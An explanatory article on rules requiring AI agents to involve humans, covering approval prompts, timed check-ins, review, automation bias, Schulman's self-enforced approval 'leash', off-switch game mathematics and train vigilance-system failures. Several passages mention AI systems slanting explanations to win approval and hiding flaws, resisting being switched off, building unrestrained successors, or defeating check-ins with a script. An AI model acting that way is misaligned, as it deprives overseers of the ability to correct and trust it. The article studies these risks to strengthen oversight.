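# Requiring AI systems to keep humans involved: how mandatory approvals, check-ins and feedback work and fail

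## What a duty to involve humans is meant to achieve

An engagement requirement is a rule that an AI system must involve a human at stated moments, intervals or stages of its work. Legislators write such rules into statutes, of which the European Union's AI Act is the best known. Companies build them into products, and researchers propose stricter versions for more capable systems. The rules matter more now that AI agents are common. An agent is a program that uses a language model to plan a task and then carries out the task itself, for example by sending an email or moving money.

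Suppose a woman asks an agent to go through her inbox and deal with the household bills. The agent finds a £480 invoice that appears to be from her plumber and fills in the bank's payment form. It then shows her the payee, amount and account number, and asks her to allow or refuse the payment. This is an approval prompt, which means the system can't continue until she answers. She may notice that the account number has changed and that the email came from a fraudster if she checks the number against last year's invoice, but if she presses "allow" because the last forty bills were fine, the fraudster gets the money.

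Payments are a standard point at which to require human approval. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations that deploy agents, lists payments, permanent deletions and outgoing messages among the irreversible actions that should wait for a human. It also recommends prompting a human when an agent behaves unusually, such as by choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.

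### Four forms of engagement

Approval before action, the form in the plumber's case, requires a person to agree to a decision before it takes effect. A timed check-in requires the woman to respond at set intervals, such as every thirty minutes, whatever the agent is doing. Someone must decide beforehand whether the agent stops, waits or carries on if she doesn't respond, and much of the check-in's value depends on this default on silence. In after-the-fact review, a person examines all or a sample of the decisions that have already taken effect. The woman might, for example, read through the week's payments on Sunday evening. With continuing feedback, people rate or correct what the system does, and its developer uses their judgements to train it further.

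An older vocabulary classifies AI systems by the human's role in their decisions. In the *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, which Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) published in 2020, a human is "in the loop" when the system cannot complete a decision until a person acts, as when software suggests diagnoses and a doctor chooses. A human "on the loop" (or "over" it) watches while the system acts by itself and can step in, much as a driver can depart from a navigation system's route. With the human "out of the loop", nobody can override the system, which may be fine for an online shop's product recommendations. Under the framework, the choice among these depends mainly on the probability and severity of harm, but also on feasibility. Grab, a ride-hailing company among its case studies, makes over 5,000 trip allocations a minute, too many for people to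 approve each one.

Approval prompts require a person to approve an action before the system takes it. Timed check-ins test whether the person supervising the system is still there. Review and feedback happen after the system has acted.

People who call for "a human in the loop" often want different things, partly because the phrase has roots in several fields. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces it to aviation, where the human prevents accidents; to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises an attack; and to machine learning, where the human supplies training data. The user of an AI agent now fills all three roles at once, usually while trying to do other work.

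### Five purposes

In *Humans in the Loop*, the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list the roles a human may play in an automated decision, from correcting errors and bias to justifying the outcome and protecting the dignity of the person it affects. They want regulators to choose deliberately among these roles. For AI systems that take actions, most demands for human involvement have one or more of five purposes, and the four forms serve some of these purposes much better than others.

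Most people think of a duty to involve humans as a way to prevent harmful acts. Approval is the only form of the duty that aims directly at this. A check-in every thirty minutes prevents a harm only if the harm takes longer than that to happen. Review comes too late unless someone can undo the act. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) gives the example of banks, which sometimes discover a fraud after the transfer and still reverse it. Feedback may make the next bad payment less likely, but it can't reverse a payment already made.

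Keeping the ability to stop the system is a separate purpose because it must also cover actions that nobody foresaw and that are therefore not on any list of things to ask about. Timed check-ins suit this purpose best, provided the system stops if nobody responds. An approval prompt lets a person stop the agent only if it reaches an action that triggers the prompt. The stop also has to be safe. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) observes that when an industrial process is simple and cheap to shut down, the machinery should do so automatically, but an aircraft in flight needs someone or something to stabilise it. After-the-fact methods don't help preserve the ability to stop a system, and Manheim and Homewood call them insufficient for preventing loss of control of an AI system.

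An agent's aims can become outdated and lead it to do the wrong thing, for example when the woman changes plumbers, or loses her job and wants every bill paid on the last possible day. Refusing a payment blocks that payment but doesn't change what the agent will try next unless the refusal is added to its instructions or training. Feedback is therefore the natural tool for correcting aims, and review is a good source of it because some faults only show across many decisions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a designer who watches for a model's performance drifting over many tasks and eventually retrains it. Approval can also provide feedback if the person may do more than say yes or no, and IMDA suggests letting people edit an agent's plan before it runs. But a careless approval can also be recorded in the training data as a success.

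A fourth purpose is to make a person responsible. Approval and review both do this easily because they record who signed and when, but someone who prevents nothing can still sign. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) finds that failures in these arrangements are often outside the human's control and warns against making the human a scapegoat. Gaube and colleagues similarly criticise designs that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do it. Blaming the woman for the plumber fraud seems fair if the prompt showed her the account number and she had time to check it. If the prompt read only "Pay plumber?", whoever designed it is largely to blame.

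The remaining aim is to keep people competent, so that somebody can still do the work, or judge it, when the system fails. None of the four forms achieves this by default. A person who only reads summaries and presses a button doesn't practise the work itself. Bainbridge suggested that plant operators take manual control for a short period in every shift, or train on a simulator if they can't. Mitchell and colleagues propose much the same for people who supervise agents. They recommend that supervisors regularly do the task unaided and that reviewers be required to write down their own answer before they see the machine's. With that rule, approval and review exercise the skill they depend on, but take much longer.

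### Control and oversight

Regulators are likely to write "human oversight" whether they want to stop fraudulent payments or to have someone on record as responsible, though these aims need different rules. The AI Act, the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST and the OECD's AI principles all rely on such language. Manheim and Homewood argue that its vagueness could undermine the design and testing of supervised systems, and they propose splitting the idea in two.

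Control, in their usage, is operational, takes place before or during the system's operation, and aims to prevent failures. Payment caps and approval prompts are examples. Oversight either takes place afterwards or belongs to policy and governance. It is meant to detect failures, repair them and give people reasons to avoid the next one, through means such as audits, accident reports, liability and appeals to a human. Some oversight does try to prevent harm, such as an alarm that alerts a person to unusual behaviour, but the alarm can prevent harm only if the person also has a control to use, such as a way to freeze the account.

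Rules that blur this distinction can fail in two ways. If a rule requires only "oversight" where harm is fast and permanent, a company could comply by auditing the logs once a month, which wouldn't prevent the harm. Other rules may require real-time human judgement where no human can supply it. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a language model changing code in a complex system. They argue that watching the changes as they happen is not meaningful, because even the system's developers often don't understand what a change will do, and that automated tests or formal proofs are better suited. If a rule still requires a human approver, the result is a "veneer of human oversight" on an automated process.

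An arrangement for involving humans can also stop working when the system is used differently, even if the rule stays the same. A self-driving car may rely on a passenger to take the wheel in heavy rain, which is reasonable until the operator starts using the car to carry children. A car that pulls over and waits for instructions needs somebody to notice that it has stopped, and on a delivery run there may be nobody inside.

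The boundary between oversight and having a human in the loop is not always sharp. A factory line where a human inspector rejects bad products can count as a machine under oversight or as a single system with a human in the loop. Manheim and Homewood leave that choice to management, so long as it documents the arrangement clearly. Gaube and colleagues use "oversight" for both, including when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report before it does harm. The timing of the human's action matters more than the term, so a rule has to settle for each risk whether the human acts before or after the harm and, if after, whether the harm can still be put right.

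### Counting what a reviewer catches

Even a reviewer who acts in time will miss some dangerous actions and stop some harmless ones. The catch rate is the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer stops, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that the reviewer stops. The base rate is the share of all actions that are dangerous.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 actions, 5 are dangerous (a base rate of 0.5%). The reviewer catches 80% of the dangerous actions and wrongly stops 2% of the safe ones.

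| | Reviewer stops it | Reviewer allows it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Harmless | about 20 | about 975 | 995 |

This reviewer is good, but only 4 of about 24 stops are correct, or one in six, because the base rate of dangerous actions is low. Harmless actions outnumber dangerous ones by 199 to 1, so even a small percentage of them is a lot of actions. If 50 of the 1,000 actions were dangerous, the same reviewer would make 40 correct stops and 19 mistaken ones.

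Whether 4 correct stops justify 20 mistaken ones depends on what is at stake. Delaying 20 plumbers is worthwhile if it keeps 4 bank accounts from being emptied, but 20 mistaken stops probably aren't justified when the agent is sorting holiday photographs.

The table also shows why overall accuracy is a bad measure of a reviewer. A reviewer who allows everything without looking is right 995 times in 1,000, while the careful reviewer is right about 979 times. An employer who judges reviewers by their speed or their agreement with the system will prefer the one who allows everything.

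Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which people gather cues until they have enough evidence to step in. On this view, a more suspicious reviewer tends to catch more harmful actions but also to stop more harmless ones, unless better information makes the two easier to tell apart. For example, showing the woman last year's account number beside the new one would raise her catch rate more than telling her to be careful.

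Manheim and Homewood mention coverage times detection times remediation as a simple metric for review after the event. If a reviewer samples a tenth of the actions, spots 80% of the bad ones in the sample and can undo half of those, the review repairs 4% of the harm (0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5). It may still be worth having, because the company can learn from it what to fix.

### Why the human part cannot be assumed to work

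The 80% in this calculation is a generous assumption. At a base rate of 0.5%, only one action in 200 is dangerous, and the reviewer learns from the other 199 that the system is reliable. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Mosier and colleagues, whose definition *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes, distinguish errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, from errors of commission, in which they follow a machine's wrong advice. The woman who overlooks the changed account number because the agent raised no warning makes an error of omission. If the agent had labelled the account "verified" and she had believed it over her own records, she would have made an error of commission.

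Trained professionals also tend to accept a computer's mistakes. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious-disease medicine, recounts a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and patients received unnecessary drugs in a tenth. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* concludes that some methods reduce this bias but none reliably removes it, and that heavy workload, complex tasks and time pressure make it worse. Singapore's guidance for AI agents lists the bias as a growing concern, and Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the May 2026 revision added case studies of how organisations deal with it.

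Bainbridge had explained much of the difficulty by 1983, writing about process plants and flight decks. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who typically has to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. Both jobs are harder than they look. Taking over requires skill, which fades with disuse, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. It also requires a sense of what the process is doing at that moment. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to develop this, but an operator summoned by an alarm doesn't have that time. Monitoring is hard because it requires sustained attention. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happened.

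A company installs a computer because it decides better or faster than the operator, then asks the operator to check its decisions. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". The operator can judge whether a result looks acceptable, but cannot verify in real time that the computer is following its rules.

For AI agents, the vigilance finding counts most heavily against relying on a human on the loop, because it concerns passive watching. Approval prompts and timed check-ins demand a response, but plants had tried that too, by making operators keep a written log of the readings, and Bainbridge remarks that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents itself weakens the judgement that supervision needs. Theirs is a position paper that relies partly on developers' own reports and early studies, so the size of the effect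 is uncertain, but its direction is what four decades of research on automation would suggest.

Human involvement can still be useful, but a rule has to cover more than the presence of a person, so Crootof and colleagues urge policymakers to regulate the human and machine together as one system. Training is part of that. Bainbridge thought the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, might require the greatest investment in training. That expense could offset some of the savings for a company that bought the system to cut staff costs.

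## John Schulman's proposal: an AI that must obtain informed approval

One way to deal with careless approval is to make the AI responsible for the approver's understanding. John Schulman, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, suggested this in *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2023), a short talk at the New Orleans Alignment Workshop, which the research organisation FAR AI hosted on 10 and 11 December 2023. Tan (2024), in *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023*, counts 149 participants and lists keeping humans in the loop among the topics of the lightning talks. FAR AI's *New Orleans Alignment Workshop* (2023) dates the recording 9 December, a day before the event opened, so Schulman probably spoke on the 10th or 11th.

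### A leash that the AI enforces on itself

In Schulman's scenario, people could lose control of their institutions without any AI disobeying them. Developers have more or less solved alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. But if AI outperforms people at basically every job, companies will have a strong economic reason to let it make more of their decisions and eventually run the company. AI-run companies could operate much faster than human-run ones, and AI workers would be easier to manage because they don't need human pay or motivation. The same pressure might apply to armies and governments.

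Schulman proposed that developers build sufficiently capable systems to limit their own autonomy by asking a human before they take any consequential action. He offered this as an alternative to others' suggestions of pausing development or avoiding risky kinds of training, such as reinforcement learning on long tasks, and called his own proposal "deeply flawed in its own ways". He called the limit a leash, but conceded that the word is slightly wrong because the model itself enforces the limit.

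Approval would count only if the person understood why the AI proposed the action and what its benefits and drawbacks were, so pressing "Okay" would not be enough by itself. The AI might therefore have to teach the person the relevant background and perhaps quiz them on it. For the plumber's invoice, the agent would point out that the account number differs from last year's and explain that a transfer to a fraudster may be hard to recover. It would then ask the woman to say whose account would receive the money, and hold the payment until she could answer.

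Someone also has to define "consequential". Schulman's examples were a transaction above a certain value and an action that significantly affects a person, such as firing someone, but he set no thresholds. He thought work could start at once, since an assistant that asks before spending money or giving a password to another site also protects its user against phishing. His examples overlap with IMDA's list of actions that should wait for a human, so the distinctive part of his proposal is the AI's duty to make the approver understand what they are approving.

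Self-enforcement has an advantage over an outside filter, because a capable model could recognise that an action is consequential even if nobody had listed it. But the limit is then only as reliable as the training that produced it. Unlike a payment cap at the bank, the leash depends on the AI being aligned. That is consistent with Schulman's premise that alignment has gone well, but it makes the leash a poor safeguard against an AI trying to escape control.

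### Pressure to drop the rule, and pressure to keep it too long

Schulman expected a lot of pressure to get rid of the leash because it slows things down. That pressure can arise even without a competitive market. Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* describes how its writer got annoyed at approving one command after another from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and gave it blanket permission for many common ones. Similarly, Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, argues that an AI that lets people switch it off is a safeguard only if people judge well when to do so and then act on their judgement, and they may prefer to keep enjoying its benefits.

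Schulman thought the most serious flaw was political. Once regulators are involved, they will feel pressure to stop AI from doing things it should be allowed to do. New York's subway trains still have conductors, he said, because the conductors' union lobbied for them. He could imagine similar lobbying in every job category, which would remove many of the benefits of AI.

Both objections could be right. Companies in a hurry might drop human approval where it matters, while well-organised professions keep it where it is unnecessary. A rule that requires a human signature protects the signer's job even if the signature never improves a decision, so the rule's survival is weak evidence that it works.

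### What an approval is worth

The talk contained no evidence that asking leads to better decisions. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a simple model of when asking should help. A robot aims to do what is best for a human, but it is unsure how much she would value the result of an action it is considering. It can act at once and bypass her, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

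Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −15 with probability 0.4. If the human judges correctly, she knows which value applies, but the robot doesn't.

| What the robot does | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 15 | 0 |
| Asks a perfect judge | 0.6 × 10 | 6 |
| Asks a judge who is wrong 20% of the time | 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 15 | 3.6 |
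| Asks someone who approves everything | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 15 | 0 |

The perfect judge adds 6 by allowing every good action and blocking every bad one. The fallible judge blocks 80% of bad actions and 20% of good ones, and still adds 3.6. Someone who approves everything adds nothing, and makes the outcome worse if the delay does any harm.

In general, the robot's incentive to ask is the expected value of asking minus the value of its best alternative:

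Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here U is the action's value to the human, π(U) is the probability that she allows an action of that value, and E denotes an average over the robot's uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always judges correctly, Δ is never negative, and it is positive if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. This is because she allows the action if it is good and prevents the harm by refusing if it is bad.

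When the human can make mistakes, whether the robot should ask depends on how confident it already is. If the action in the example is instead good with probability 0.9, acting at once is worth 7.5. A perfect judge would raise this to 9, but the judge who is wrong 20% of the time lowers it to 6.9, because most of the actions she blocks are now good. Asking her would be worthwhile only if she were wrong less than one time in seven. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler can't judge its driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

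They also derive a formula for the case in which the robot's uncertainty follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

The term π′(U) measures how quickly the chance of permission rises as the action gets better, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. If a person rubber-stamps requests, and so is equally likely to approve good and bad actions, π′ is zero and the first term disappears, however uncertain the robot is. The rest of the formula is zero at best, so asking can't help.

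Making the robot as uncertain as possible for safety, so that it always asks, also makes it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, and excess uncertainty reduced its value more when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the result as a fine balance, because a robot that is too certain may not let an irrational human switch it off and one that is too uncertain is too inefficient to be useful.

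The game also shows that part of Schulman's proposal needs a separate justification. The robot in the game asks only when asking improves the expected outcome, whereas the leash would make it ask even when its confidence is justified. With the action that is good 90% of the time and the fallible judge, obeying the leash lowers the expected payoff per decision from 7.5 to 6.9. Schulman might accept that loss, since he wants people to keep decision-making power even over an AI that decides well, a goal the game's payoffs don't include.

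### Why the approver has to understand

In the off-switch game, the human knows everything the AI knows. That is unrealistic when the AI has read 4,000 emails and the human has read only the subject lines. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that an AI sometimes does better by not asking, even when it shares the human's goals and the human is perfectly rational.

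The main example involves deleting files. The human's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has code that works on only one version, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running code for version 1.0 is worth +3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, where it fails harmlessly. Running code for version 2.0 is worth +5 on version 2.0 and −5 on version 1.0, where it crashes the computer.

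If the AI always asks without explaining what kind of code it has, the human's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. The AI does better if it asks only about new code and immediately runs old code, where the worst outcome is mild. That policy is worth 1.75, and Garber and colleagues show that no other policy does as well under these conditions.

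If the AI tells her which version the code is for, she can approve the two matching combinations and refuse the others, which is worth (3 + 5) ÷ 4, or 2. So in this example, an uninformed approver does worse than an AI that partly bypasses her, and an informed approver does better than both. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the AI can communicate everything it has observed, the human can make all the decisions with no loss of value.

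This is the best theoretical support for Schulman's insistence on understanding, but it depends on communicating everything. Garber and colleagues also find cases in which limited communication between the human and the AI makes the AI defer less often than it would with none. They assume that asking takes no time or effort and that the human is perfectly rational. In practice, teaching someone enough to judge a company's merger could take days, and a summary short enough to read in a minute may omit a fact that would change the person's decision.

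Another weakness of a quiz is that it tests whether the person absorbed the explanation, but not whether the explanation is correct. If the fraudster's email deceived the agent too, the agent would teach the woman that the new account belongs to her plumber, and she would pass. The agent might also slant its explanation. Garber and colleagues cite research on how AI trained on ratings from people who see only part of its work can learn to present work that looks good and hides its flaws. An AI trained to win approval might learn to teach in the same way. It would help to take some of the facts from a source the agent doesn't control, such as the bank's record of whom she has paid before.

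### Learning by asking for help

The off-switch game covers a single decision. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends it to a series of decisions in which the AI chooses between acting and asking, and uses rewards to learn when to ask. An agent that works for months could also learn from the answers and need to ask less often. Several researchers have studied how much an agent can reduce its questions this way when some mistakes are permanent.

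In their models, the agent can call on a mentor, usually a human expert, who shows it what to do or takes over for a while. A mentor has an easier task than Schulman's approver. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, note that a mentor may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never take those actions. For example, a bookkeeper who always pays the correct account might still approve a payment to the wrong one when an agent proposes it. The theorems therefore support asking a human what they would do more directly than they support asking a human to approve a proposed action.

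Most learning algorithms are unsuitable for high-stakes work because they learn by trying everything. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that must avoid irreparable mistakes. It never sees how risky its actions were, and learns only by asking a mentor. The researchers first prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if its mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, where an answer in one gives no information about the others. An agent that rarely asks has to guess without information in most sections, and over enough decisions the small risks from wrong guesses add up to a near-certain catastrophe.

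To avoid this, the agent needs a world with more structure. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalisation, meaning that what the mentor would do in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. They also assume that the mentor follows a decision rule from a known family simple enough to learn from examples. Under these conditions, the total risk of catastrophe their 2024 algorithm adds to the mentor's own falls towards zero as the number of decisions grows. The share of decisions on which it asks the mentor also falls towards zero.

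The algorithm has a default policy, which it improves by asking the mentor at random moments. Before following that policy, it looks for a similar past situation in which the mentor chose the same action. If there isn't one, it asks the mentor. The random questions keep the number of mistakes low, and the check for similar situations keeps each mistake from being very dangerous.

A newer paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), extends the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to doing the job well. It proves that the agent's average performance approaches the mentor's while its questions become rarer, even when some errors are permanent and nobody resets the agent. But the guaranteed decline in questions can be extremely slow. Over T decisions, the upper bound on the number of questions grows roughly as T raised to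 the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constant factors, over a million decisions this allows questions on about 3% of them if n is 1, but on about 53% if n is 10. With ten dimensions, the bound would reach 1% only after 10⁴⁴ decisions.

An inbox has far more than ten dimensions. Plaut and colleagues call their bounds "only barely sublinear" when n is large and say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They expect that giving the agent a set of examples at the start could improve the numbers significantly. The theorem therefore shows that an agent can become self-sufficient without taking chances on irreversible actions, but it doesn't provide a practical schedule for withdrawing supervision.

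### Caution without a measure of similarity

Cohen and Hutter's agent instead considers many possible models of the world, each with a probability. It selects the most probable models until they cover, say, 95% of its belief, then chooses the plan with the best worst-case result among them. It calls the mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better than this cautious plan, or when every plan has a worst-case result of zero.

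This caution extends to disasters that the designers never thought of. For any event that has never happened, some model of the world agrees with everything the agent has seen but predicts that rewards will stop for ever once the event occurs. A sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps this model under consideration and so avoids causing the event. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with high probability, such an agent will never be the first to cause a given event, provided a computer could recognise the event within set limits of time and memory. The agent also eventually performs at least as well as its mentor, and the probability that it asks the mentor goes to zero. However, no practical computer could run the agent in a complex environment, and the proofs don't show how long any of this takes.

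The successor to this work, *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), does give rates. Actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent treats a very large loss, −L, as possible. Once it has learned to expect good rewards, it has little to gain from a novel scheme compared with what it could lose. If its estimate of future value drops to −1 or below, a mentor takes over until the estimate recovers. The expected number of steps on which this happens stays below a fixed limit, however long the agent runs.

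Mentors also take turns at random so the agent can learn from them. The chance that a turn begins at step t is t^(−1/3), which is one in ten at step 1,000 and one in a hundred at step 1,000,000, though the turns slowly get longer. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, if L is large enough, the agent's own policy never causes a given event before a mentor has done so. The required L doubles with each extra bit in the shortest program that can recognise the event, so simple catastrophes are much easier to guard against than complicated ones. A larger L also makes the agent more timid. The agent can't distinguish harmful novelty from useful novelty, so it might never discover a better way to do something if none of its mentors could have found it.

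### Asking when unsure or asking by the clock

These results favour asking when the agent is unsure over asking at fixed intervals. Suppose an agent pays 1,000 bills, of which 20 are unlike any it has handled before. Asking the user about every twentieth bill would interrupt her 50 times and cover, on average, only one of the unfamiliar bills, whereas asking about each unfamiliar bill would cover all 20 with 20 interruptions. Even if the agent recognised only 15 of them and raised 15 false alarms, it would cover those 15 with 30 prompts. Fixed-interval prompts also continue at the same rate after the agent has learned the job, when fewer bills are unfamiliar.

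Both the Plaut algorithms and the Ebtekar and Cohen agent still ask some questions at random, because an agent that asked only when unsure could not correct a mistake it was confident about. The theorems also assume that the mentor always answers, so they don't apply to a timed check-in meant to find out whether anyone is there.

### A competent helper and a recognisable surprise

All the guarantees compare the agent with its mentor, so an agent with a reckless mentor can satisfy them by being equally reckless. In the 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if there isn't one, it may be better to avoid the application. Their mentor also follows a fixed policy, so it answers the ten-thousandth question as carefully as the first. Real people get tired and start approving without looking, so catch rates have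 to come from measurements of real reviewers.

Even a good mentor may take over too late. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that each mentor inherits the results of whatever the agent and other mentors have already done. They also warn that the agent might build a successor without the same restraints, and that a mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

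The other large assumption is that the agent can recognise an unfamiliar situation. In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues assume it can measure perfectly how far the present situation is from earlier ones. They describe the equivalent practical task, detecting inputs unlike the training data, as a major open problem. Whether the agent notices an important difference depends largely on how it represents what it sees. In their example, a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray looks almost the same as a 3 mm one. If the danger rises sharply above 3 mm, an agent that represents only the spot's size will treat a dangerous case as a familiar one.

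The plumber fraud exploits this weakness. The fraudster makes the invoice as similar as possible to last year's, so an agent that compares sender, layout and amount would find it familiar and pay. It would ask only if its representation gave great weight to the new account number. Under Schulman's rule, a payment above the threshold requires approval even if the agent notices nothing strange. This is a good reason to keep a fixed list of costly, hard-to-reverse actions that require approval, alongside any rule that relies on the agent's own uncertainty, even though the list means more prompts.

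## Prompts by the clock: trains, cars and chatbot reminders

A train keeps moving if its driver falls asleep, so railways have long used timed check-ins, run by a device called an alerter or vigilance system. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Locomotive Alerters Resetting Without Direct Engineer Action* (2015) explains that an alerter monitors the driver's use of the controls and sounds an alarm in the cab if the driver does nothing for a certain time. If the driver still doesn't respond, the alerter cuts the engine to idle and brakes the train to a stop. Drivers can also reset the timer with a button, because long stretches of track need little driving.

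### The US alerter rule

Section 229.140 of Title 49 of the US Code of Federal Regulations covers freight locomotives that lead a train at more than 25 miles per hour. In the text that FindLaw reproduces, the time before the alarm must be within ten seconds of this value:

Interval in seconds = 2,400 ÷ speed in miles per hour

The interval is therefore about 40 seconds at 60 mph and about 80 seconds at 30 mph. Below 20 mph, it is between 110 and 130 seconds. Locomotives that entered service since June 2013 must also show a visual warning at least five seconds before the alarm.

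Multiplying the interval by the speed always gives two-thirds of a mile, so the formula in effect limits how far a train can travel without any input from its driver.

The timer restarts when the driver presses the button or uses the throttle, horn, bell or certain brake controls. Before departure, the railway has to test the alerter by letting the timer run out and checking that the brakes come on. The test can't show whether a driver who presses the button is watching the track.

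### Answering the alarm without noticing it

In March 2024, a 1.4 km iron-ore train ran into the back of another near Port Hedland in Western Australia. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) report *Low-speed collision between trains MO5519A and MO5519B, at Finucane Island Balloon Loop* (2024) reconstructs the last minutes from the locomotive's data. The vigilance system ran on a 90-second cycle in which a light flashed at 70 seconds, a sound began at 75 and grew louder, and emergency braking started at 90. The driver set the train moving and then answered four audible alerts.

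| Time | Driver's response, seconds into the cycle | Distance to the train ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 04:33:28 | 80 | 543 m |
| 04:34:49 | 78 | 472 m |
| 04:36:08 | 79 | 304 m |
| 04:37:28 | 80 | 47 m |
| 04:37:42 | Collision at 12 km/h | 0 m |

The driver, who had over 30 years' experience, was unhurt. They remembered none of the alerts and thought they must have had a microsleep, a lapse into sleep lasting a few seconds. They had been sleeping badly, with the light on, after two spider bites at the staff accommodation, but reported feeling wide awake before the crash. About an hour earlier, with the train practically stationary, they had answered another four alerts that they didn't remember either.

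If the driver had fainted, the system would have applied the brakes ten seconds after the first unanswered alert in the table, with more than 500 metres to spare. But this driver was just alert enough to keep pressing the button that prevented the braking. The ATSB found that vigilance systems can detect a driver who is absent or completely incapacitated, but are less effective with one who is tired or distracted, because pressing the button becomes a reflex.

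The same weakness had already contributed to a death. ATSB's *Collision between freight trains 7MP5 and 2K66, at Jumperkine, Western Australia* (2024) describes a night in December 2019 when a driver passed 33 green signals in a row over more than two hours, then passed a yellow and a red and hit a stationary grain train. The driver kept answering the vigilance alarms throughout, but more and more slowly over the last 35 minutes. The slowing was a sign of fatigue, but the system registered only whether the driver answered.

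The system also reacted too slowly to prevent a collision. It showed a visual alarm after 40 seconds without activity, sounded an audible alarm ten seconds later, and braked after that. At 72 km/h, the train covered a kilometre in those 50 seconds, but the stationary train was only about 800 metres beyond the red signal. A driver who pressed the button at the signal and then lost consciousness would have hit the other train before the system braked.

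After the Jumperkine collision, the operator, Pacific National, put a second person in the cab between midnight and 6 a.m. and introduced a check-in every 30 to 45 minutes for services that ran late into those hours. The second person probably helps more than the check-ins. The driver had spoken by radio with a passing train about 13 minutes before the collision, so he would have been awake and able to answer a check-in at that moment.

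After the Port Hedland collision, the mining company BHP proposed prompting drivers at random intervals and requiring them to vary the input they use for consecutive resets. Both changes would make it harder to respond by muscle memory. But a driver can press the right button and still miss the train ahead, because neither change makes the right response depend on what is on the track.

### When a machine answers

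In August 2014, two Union Pacific freight trains collided head-on at Hoxie, Arkansas, at about 2:28 a.m. Two crew members died and two others suffered serious injuries. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that both crew members on the southbound train had fallen asleep and missed signals to slow down and stop. According to the NTSB's *Collision of Two Union Pacific Railroad Freight Trains*, an automatic horn contributed to the accident by disabling the alerter.

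US trains sound a long-long-short-long horn pattern at public road crossings, and this locomotive had a device that repeated the pattern automatically. The engineer switched it on nearly five minutes before the collision, and it ran for just over four minutes. When the Federal Railroad Administration tested another locomotive from the same series of 40, every blast restarted the alerter's timer, although the engineer had started only the first. Occupational Health & Safety's *NTSB Meeting on 2014 Freight Trains' Collision* (2016) quotes Christopher Hart, then acting chairman of the NTSB, who said the devices had treated automated events "as if they had been human inputs".

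The horn stopped 44 seconds before impact, but at 45 mph the alerter sounded only after 53 seconds of inactivity. It could have sounded during two earlier periods if the horn had not kept resetting it. The Federal Railroad Administration said it could not determine whether an alarm would have prevented the collision. The Port Hedland case supports that caution, since a drowsy engineer might simply have pressed the button.

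So an alerter proves that someone is present only if nothing but a person can reset it. This is why the US rule requires direct action by the engineer. A similar rule for AI agents is likely to have the same problem, because a short script can press "continue" every thirty minutes.

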